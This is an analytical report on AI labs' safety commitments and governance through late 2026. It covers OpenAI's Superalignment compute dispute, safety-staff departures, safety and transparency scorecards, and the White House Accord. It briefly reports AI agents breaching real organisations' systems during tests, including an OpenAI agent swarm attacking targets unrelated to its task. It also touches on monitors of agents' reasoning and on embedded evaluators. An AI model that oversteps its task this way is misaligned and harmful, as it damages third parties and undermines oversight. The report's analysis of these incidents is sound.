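In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over the next four years. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever never received anything close to that share. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn, and OpenAI did not comment. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

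OpenAI answered the charge later in 2024, in a letter to US senators. It said that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, and that OpenAI was keeping it. This is hard to accept, because OpenAI originally made the pledge while introducing one particular team. But nobody outside the company can check either account, since OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 or how much it has since used for safety work.

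Even the team didn't know exactly what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said the promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the third reading, OpenAI still has until July 2027 to deliver.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by a certain date. Suppose this would have supplied 100 units over the four years, of which OpenAI owed its safety researchers 20. If the company then bought many more chips and used 1,000 units in all, it could keep its promise with 2% of its computing. Delivering the 20 units late would also be much easier than delivering them in 2023, when chips were scarce and every product team wanted them.

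Five of the sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and stopped coming to work, because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short from the start. If the five are right, the failed attempt to enforce OpenAI's mission weakened its safety research for reasons largely unrelated to rival labs. Competition probably mattered too, since chips used for safety research couldn't be used for products, but Kahn's sources describe internal politics at least as much.

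### Who left, and why

Several researchers who worked on safety have given public reasons for leaving their labs:

| Who | Lab and date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI, February 2024 | A pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet launch dates |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost trust that its leaders would handle AGI responsibly |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | No complaint at the time. Said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI |
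| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Wanted to concentrate on alignment research at Anthropic. Said OpenAI had supported such work |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Wanted more independence and freedom to publish |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Constant pressure, at the company and elsewhere, to set aside what matters most |
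| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, June 2026 | The Pentagon contract |

Fortune (2024) named seven other researchers who had left OpenAI by August of that year. Kokotajlo told the magazine that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still there. This is one former employee's estimate, but it is one of the few available figures for a change in a lab's safety staff.

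Altman and Brockman replied to Leike, thanking him and agreeing that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work. They emphasized testing the models it was building more than theories about controlling future ones, so part of the dispute was over which kind of safety work deserved the resources. Later that month, Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman would lead a new Safety and Security Committee. This committee, which Altman left in September 2024, was the forerunner of the one that can now halt OpenAI's releases.

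Most of the people in the table left OpenAI, but this does not show that OpenAI treated safety worst. The number of departures also depends on how many safety researchers a lab employs and why its staff joined. A mission attracts people who care about it, and they may resign publicly when they think their employer has abandoned it. Someone who joins Meta to build advertising software has less reason to feel betrayed.

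Former employees' silence is also hard to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Some of Kahn's sources still cited fear of losing their equity as a reason for staying anonymous.

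Safety researchers who resign can also take their work to a rival lab, as Leike and Schulman did when they left OpenAI for Anthropic. Competition for staff gives a lab some reason to treat its safety researchers well, but it did not keep these two at OpenAI.

### The model card that came late

A model card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short card for it about three weeks later. In 2023 it had promised the White House to report publicly on the capabilities and safety of significant new models. Google said that the March release was "experimental" and that it would publish the documents when it made the model generally available.

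Google's promise had no deadline, so a three-week delay is not a clear breach. But people were already using the model, and they faced the same risks whether or not Google called it experimental. If a lab can decide which releases require a report, it can postpone the report without admitting it has broken a promise.

### Scoring the White House promises

Sixteen companies had made these voluntary promises to the Biden administration by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept them. They divided eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers independently answered every question for each company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed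 on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is higher than its individual scores allow.) A company that kept good defences secret to avoid helping thieves would still get a zero.

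OpenAI's first place shows that such a score may reveal little about safety effort. The study covers 2024, when OpenAI hurried the tests of GPT-4o and disbanded its Superalignment team. Neither event could lower its score directly, because Wang and colleagues excluded news reports and leaks, and gave a company credit for a good step even if it had also done something that contradicted it. One question was close to the staff's complaints: whether a company had given its trust and safety team adequate resources or real authority. OpenAI failed that question, and only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, had published enough to pass.

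### The Future of Life Institute's grades

A panel of experts can take more into account but relies more on judgment. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. They used evidence available up to 3 June, including news reports and five companies' answers to a questionnaire. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator mattered within an area, and the institute averaged their grades.

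Anthropic kept its C+ from December 2025. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Google DeepMind stayed at C, Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI fell from D to F. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F in the earlier edition for its plans to keep superintelligent AI safe. In July, no company got more than a D+ for these plans.

The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment for its wide range of tests and varied work with outside testers. This is consistent with the complaints about speed, since a lab can run many tests in too little time. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them with lasting ones.

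A company's openness also affects these grades. xAI did not answer the questionnaire, for the first time since the index began, which may partly explain its lower grade. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It is also an advocacy group, and on two of its indicators it gives companies credit for answering its own questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

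The questionnaire answers are in some ways more useful than the grades. One question asked how long any outside evaluator had continuous access to a model before its release. The two companies that answered chose "more than two weeks" from a list that went up to more than five weeks. OpenAI said that many of its teams were already using the model before outsiders finished testing it. Google said that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it and left them out of the model card, because it gives such details in fuller reports on what it considers new flagship models. Both companies make the final decision on what their own model documents include about outsiders' findings.

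### Falling transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to the way they enforce their rules for users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The researchers had replaced many of the questions and made others stricter, so the fall doesn't measure a change in openness alone. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic was one of two companies that submitted a report in 2024 but left the researchers to compile one in 2025.

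IBM, an ordinary listed company, received the highest score in the index's history, 95. It sells mainly to other businesses, as do the two developers that came next. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, or have more power to insist on answers. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest labs want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one, which would explain why they all finished in the middle.

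### Do the scores follow legal form?

| Lab | Legal form | White House promises (evidence to end of 2024) | Transparency (2025, out of 100) | Safety index (July 2026, out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 80% | 46 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Under a charity's control; a PBC since October 2025 | 83% | 35 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of a listed company | 77% (Google) | 41 (Google) | 2.01 (C) |
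| Meta | Division of a listed company | 67% | 31 | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | Ordinary company; part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Did not sign | 14 | 0.65 (F) |

The two labs with public missions rank first and second on two of the three measures, which seems to support the idea that legal form matters.

Five labs are too few to show that legal form makes a difference, though. If it made no difference and the ranking were random, the two mission-controlled labs would still take the top two places one time in ten. The three measures also aren't independent of each other, since they draw on many of the same company documents, and two researchers worked on both the White House study and the transparency index.

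Some of the differences are also small. OpenAI beat Google on the White House promises by two questions out of 30, in a study whose scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of their answers. On the safety index, OpenAI is 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind, which is 1.36 points ahead of xAI, so the ordinary companies differ far more from one another than the best of them differs from OpenAI.

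Another problem with the safety index is that one of its 37 indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety above profit. A lab can therefore gain points for having a trust, and a reader might cite those points as evidence that trusts work. Excluding the whole governance area hardly changes the labs' ranking, though. The remaining published letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI.

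Labs score higher on all three measures when they disclose more. Anthropic and OpenAI recruit staff and customers partly on their missions, so they benefit from publishing long documents about safety. Meta might do some of the same work without describing it. A high score could therefore reflect how much a lab says about safety, and the staff accounts from OpenAI suggest that this can differ from what a lab does.

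Even a perfect measure of safety effort wouldn't separate the effect of a lab's legal form from the effect of the founders who chose it. Google DeepMind is the best check, because its founders wanted a protective structure and Google refused. DeepMind's scores are close to OpenAI's, which suggests that founders, or Google's money, can explain much of what the table shows.

### How labs disclosed the 2026 incidents

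In the summer of 2026, several labs had to explain why their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic disclosed its first cases on 30 July and stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By 9 September it had disclosed four incidents and published an assessment of them. Its researchers concluded that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems they were attacking were real and not simulated.

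OpenAI was slower to disclose at least one serious case. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Fortune counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

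Labs of every legal form therefore had such incidents and disclosed some of them. The number of incidents a lab disclosed is a poor measure of how careful it was, because a lab that searches its records thoroughly will find more. The delay between an incident and its disclosure is a better measure, but outsiders can calculate it only if they know both dates, and even then they may not know when the lab discovered the incident.

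Written rules on notifying authorities were weak before the incidents. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if tests showed a model was too dangerous to release under its own framework. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share relevant information with governments in such a case.

### Is safety effort growing or shrinking?

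None of the five labs appears to have published how its safety spending, safety staff or share of computing power for safety has changed over time. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety teams. Only Z.ai, a Chinese lab, gave a number, "10+", and that team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes.

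Wan and colleagues asked developers how they divide computing power between teams. An honest answer could show what share goes to safety, but computing is one of the subjects companies disclose least about.

The available figures on safety staffing are too scattered to combine into a trend. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when the company disbanded it. Google moved about 90 people out of DeepMind in 2026, but they worked on responsibility more broadly. Headcounts also depend on what a lab calls safety. The same lab can report hundreds of safety staff if it includes engineers who train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but might have only a few dozen if it counts just the people who study how to control future systems.

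A lab's safety staff can also grow in number while shrinking as a share of the company. Suppose a lab has 50 safety researchers among 1,000 employees, and three years later has 100 among 4,000. Their number has doubled, but their share has fallen from 5% to 2.5%. Which change matters depends on the work. Twice as many researchers can do twice as many studies of how models deceive users, but if the lab releases eight times as many models, each one will get a quarter as much attention as before.

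There are some signs that labs have done more on safety as competition has grown. OpenAI told the institute that it now uses one of its most capable models to monitor the coding agents it runs internally, including their reasoning, and to report suspicious behaviour. It has also added tests in which a simulated user in distress has a long conversation with a model. Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to cover models that manipulate people or resist human control. Meta pays outsiders to find weaknesses that could lead to a catastrophe. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed Astra, one of its most important products, out of concern that hackers could use it to overwhelm human defenders.

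These measures make it hard to argue that competition simply drives safety effort down. But the models also became much more dangerous over the same period, so a lab might need to do far more just to keep the risk the same. The measures may also be a response to regulation. The institute's report connects the labs' fuller safety frameworks with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blames the labs for not pushing earlier to turn their voluntary promises into law, and argues that the race might not have escalated if they had.

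Customers may also occasionally reward caution. Axios notes that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. This fits Tsoy's model, but the refusal was front-page news, and hardly any of those customers would have noticed three more weeks of safety testing.

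## Agreements between rival labs

In mathematical models of a race, a rule shared by all labs reduces the danger much more than one lab's restraint does. Joint promises are therefore a good test of whether labs can escape the pressure to race. Rival labs have signed several since 2023, but none of these promises limits how fast a lab may develop AI.

### Promises before 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their capabilities. Nine more companies joined later. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what the average signatory had promised.

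Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety research and good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum cannot stop a member from releasing a model.

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the promise closest to an agreement to stop. They said they would publish safety frameworks, and would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, so a lab under pressure from rivals could choose lenient ones or revise them later. The signatories included American labs and Zhipu AI, a Chinese lab now called Z.ai, which shows that labs from both countries can at least sign the same document.

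### September 2026

The calls for a slowdown in 2026 came after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a dire public warning about the threat AI poses to humanity. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) places the labs' change of tone in the days after this warning.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing down (Amodei, 2026). The first was that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

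He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now, he thought, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
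3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever others did. The second and third depended on other labs and on governments.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that rivals responded to the essay within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed early in the afternoon that labs needed to pace frontier development, and Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed "working through". Employees of frontier labs also called for pacing in an open letter. OpenAI's staff had shown in 2023 how much power employees have when they act together, but the letter didn't bind any company.

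Two days later, CNN reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that these talks had begun before the essay. They grew out of a July proposal by Hassabis for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and disciplines them under government supervision. Musk suggested instead that the big American labs and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models.

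President Trump was less receptive. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he brought the companies' leaders to the White House to sign a pact on safety.

### What each lab promised and did

| Lab | What it promised in September | Conditions | What it had done by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, and slower development | None for the evaluators. Slower development depended on the rest of the industry | Gave METR access, delayed training its next model, released Claude Fable 5.2, then paused general releases |
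| OpenAI | To match Anthropic on evaluators | Altman said it needn't wait for a new law | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific. Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction | The details had to be settled | Released four models in seven weeks |
| xAI | Nothing specific. Musk proposed that labs test each other's models | Other American and Chinese labs would take part | Continued work on Grok 4.8 and Grok 5 |
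| Meta | Nothing before the White House pact | | Signed the pact, as the other four did |

The releases of October and November don't look like a slowdown, but they are little evidence of whether the labs have slowed down since September, because the labs had probably done much of the work on these models before then. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking on 28 October, although only selected users could try it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took over first place after its release on 9 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second in mid-November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

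Anthropic is the only lab known to have delayed training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it postponed its next model's pre-training, which is the first and usually the largest stage of training, from November to January. In the meantime, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. On Gan's illustrative figures, a delay of that length would reduce the chance of winning for one of three equal labs by a little over two percentage points.

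The delay went beyond what Anthropic had promised to do alone. But the company revealed it only on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, so rivals had no chance to respond that autumn. Investors didn't seem alarmed. The shares were up about 8% that morning, though other news could have moved them.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. If a lab could otherwise produce six generations of models a year, each built with the help of the last, a 14-day wait after each would cut that to about five, and a 90-day wait to between two and three. The real effect would be smaller, because the lab could keep using its previous model while it waited. Amodei has said the wait may grow longer, and even a short one at least prevents the lab from immediately using a new model to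 develop its successor.

OpenAI's clearest step was to back the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier labs, including OpenAI and its rivals, to embed outside evaluators. Others had reason to want such a law because of OpenAI's record. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

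### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai among the executives at the meeting. Greg Brockman represented OpenAI.

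The Accord is one page long. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The Accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

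On 3 December the White House set two deadlines. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may start work a month before they know what standards to apply. As of early December, it was too soon to judge compliance.

A lab could satisfy all these requirements while developing AI as fast as it can. In his second essay, in November, Amodei listed five elements of a good federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The Accord partly covers the first three elements but not the last two. It may still make a limit on speed easier to introduce later, because people who could check compliance would already be working inside the labs.

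Labs' boards also differ in their power to stop a release. OpenAI's safety committee can halt one, while Zuckerberg and Musk could replace directors who object.

### Who checks the labs?

A lab will hesitate to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are slowing down too, and the most important activity now takes place inside the labs, on models the public may never use. If Anthropic started using a new model to develop its successor after three days instead of 14, OpenAI would have no way of knowing.

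Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators, who would have offices, badges and company laptops, and could follow a model's training as well as test the finished product. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive this kind of access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into.

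METR published its first findings under the arrangement on 5 November. Anthropic removed much of the evidence, but METR had the right to tell readers so and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing parts. This stops a lab from secretly censoring its evaluator. However, a rival that wants to know whether Anthropic is slowing down still has to trust METR's conclusions.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's word is not a sufficient check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

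Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges has a good point here, because a bank supervisor belongs to an agency that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside tests won't change companies' behaviour unless someone sets standards, hears about failures and makes the companies fix them. But an evaluator can help labs trust each other even if it can't give orders. If METR reported that Anthropic had broken its 14-day rule, or if Anthropic threw METR out, rivals would know not to rely on Anthropic's restraint.

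Musk's plan for labs to test each other's models would partly solve the problem of independence, because a competitor has a strong incentive to look for flaws. But the competitor would also have an incentive to exaggerate them, and the tests might reveal commercial secrets.

### Rivals abroad

Even a perfectly verified agreement between American labs would leave out Chinese labs. Amodei accepts that this limits how far the American labs can slow down. If they slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese labs, he wrote, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them and create a serious security risk.

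If Chinese labs were eight months behind, American labs could slow down by at most eight months before losing their lead, but Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research. The rest of that time would have to come from China's cooperation or from measures that hold China back. He supports both and has endorsed three bills meant to restrain Chinese AI, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

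Amodei thinks the easiest international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. But a training run in a data centre is much easier to hide than a missile silo, which shows up on satellite photographs.

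During a state visit in September, the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is some progress, but the hotline does not slow AI development, and Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change in attitude in China.

### Antitrust law

American labs might break the law if they agreed among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output, and a joint promise to hold back new models looks a lot like one. Customers who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

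A safety motive may not protect an agreement between labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court held, in effect, that competitors can't justify an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition is harmful. Labs that agreed to limit their pace of development because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

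Other safety measures carry less risk. A lab can hire evaluators, delay its own model or publish its safety methods without making an agreement with a rival. The Accord's audits are also easier to defend because they don't restrict what a lab may sell.

One proposed solution is an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before working on safety. That is true of anything a lab does by itself, but probably not of an agreement between labs to limit how fast they develop AI, which Amodei thinks would need government support. With an exemption, labs that could legally meet to discuss delays might also use the meetings to keep prices high. Congress could avoid much of this by writing the limit into law, since companies that merely obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other.

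### Would joint rules protect the leaders?

Sacks responded to Amodei's first essay by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls for pacing would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape the rules in their own favour.

Safety rules can protect large companies from competition, because many of the costs are the same for firms of any size. If evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would earn that in under three hours at its recent rate, while a start-up with a budget of $50 million would have to spend 40% of it. A speed limit on AI development that applied to everyone could also preserve the current ranking by making it harder for newcomers to catch up.

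A limit that applied only to the most capable models would slow the leading labs and let smaller companies gain on them. Amodei thinks a federal law should leave states free to pass stricter rules in most areas and shouldn't shield labs that comply with it from lawsuits. An incumbent seeking protection would probably want the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees with Amodei on both.

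Anthropic has since partly met Sacks's challenge by delaying a model for six weeks, although no law or agreement restrained its rivals. The delay doesn't prove that its motives are pure. But companies can profit from a rule that also protects the public, so their motives don't show whether the rule is good.

### Did legal form predict each lab's position?

A lab's legal form didn't predict who would speak up for an agreement. Anthropic made the proposal, but the first rival to support it was Musk, whose company has no binding public mission. Labs of every legal form signed the Accord.

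Legal form corresponds more closely to the details of what each lab promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs with public missions, each promised to give evaluators access, while Hassabis and Musk promised nothing as definite for their own labs. But Anthropic and OpenAI also had more to explain that month, after Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face incident. Google had shown interest too, since Hassabis had proposed the standards body in July.

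OpenAI released a new flagship model in November despite its mission, and Anthropic's delay may have been due more to its chief executive than to its structure. Neither The Straits Times nor Lotz describes any role for the trustees.

It also matters whether the person making a promise can keep it. Hassabis had already stopped running DeepMind day to day when he endorsed Amodei's essay, whereas Musk could have slowed xAI whenever he liked. According to the International Business Times UK, Musk predicted in November that Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months.
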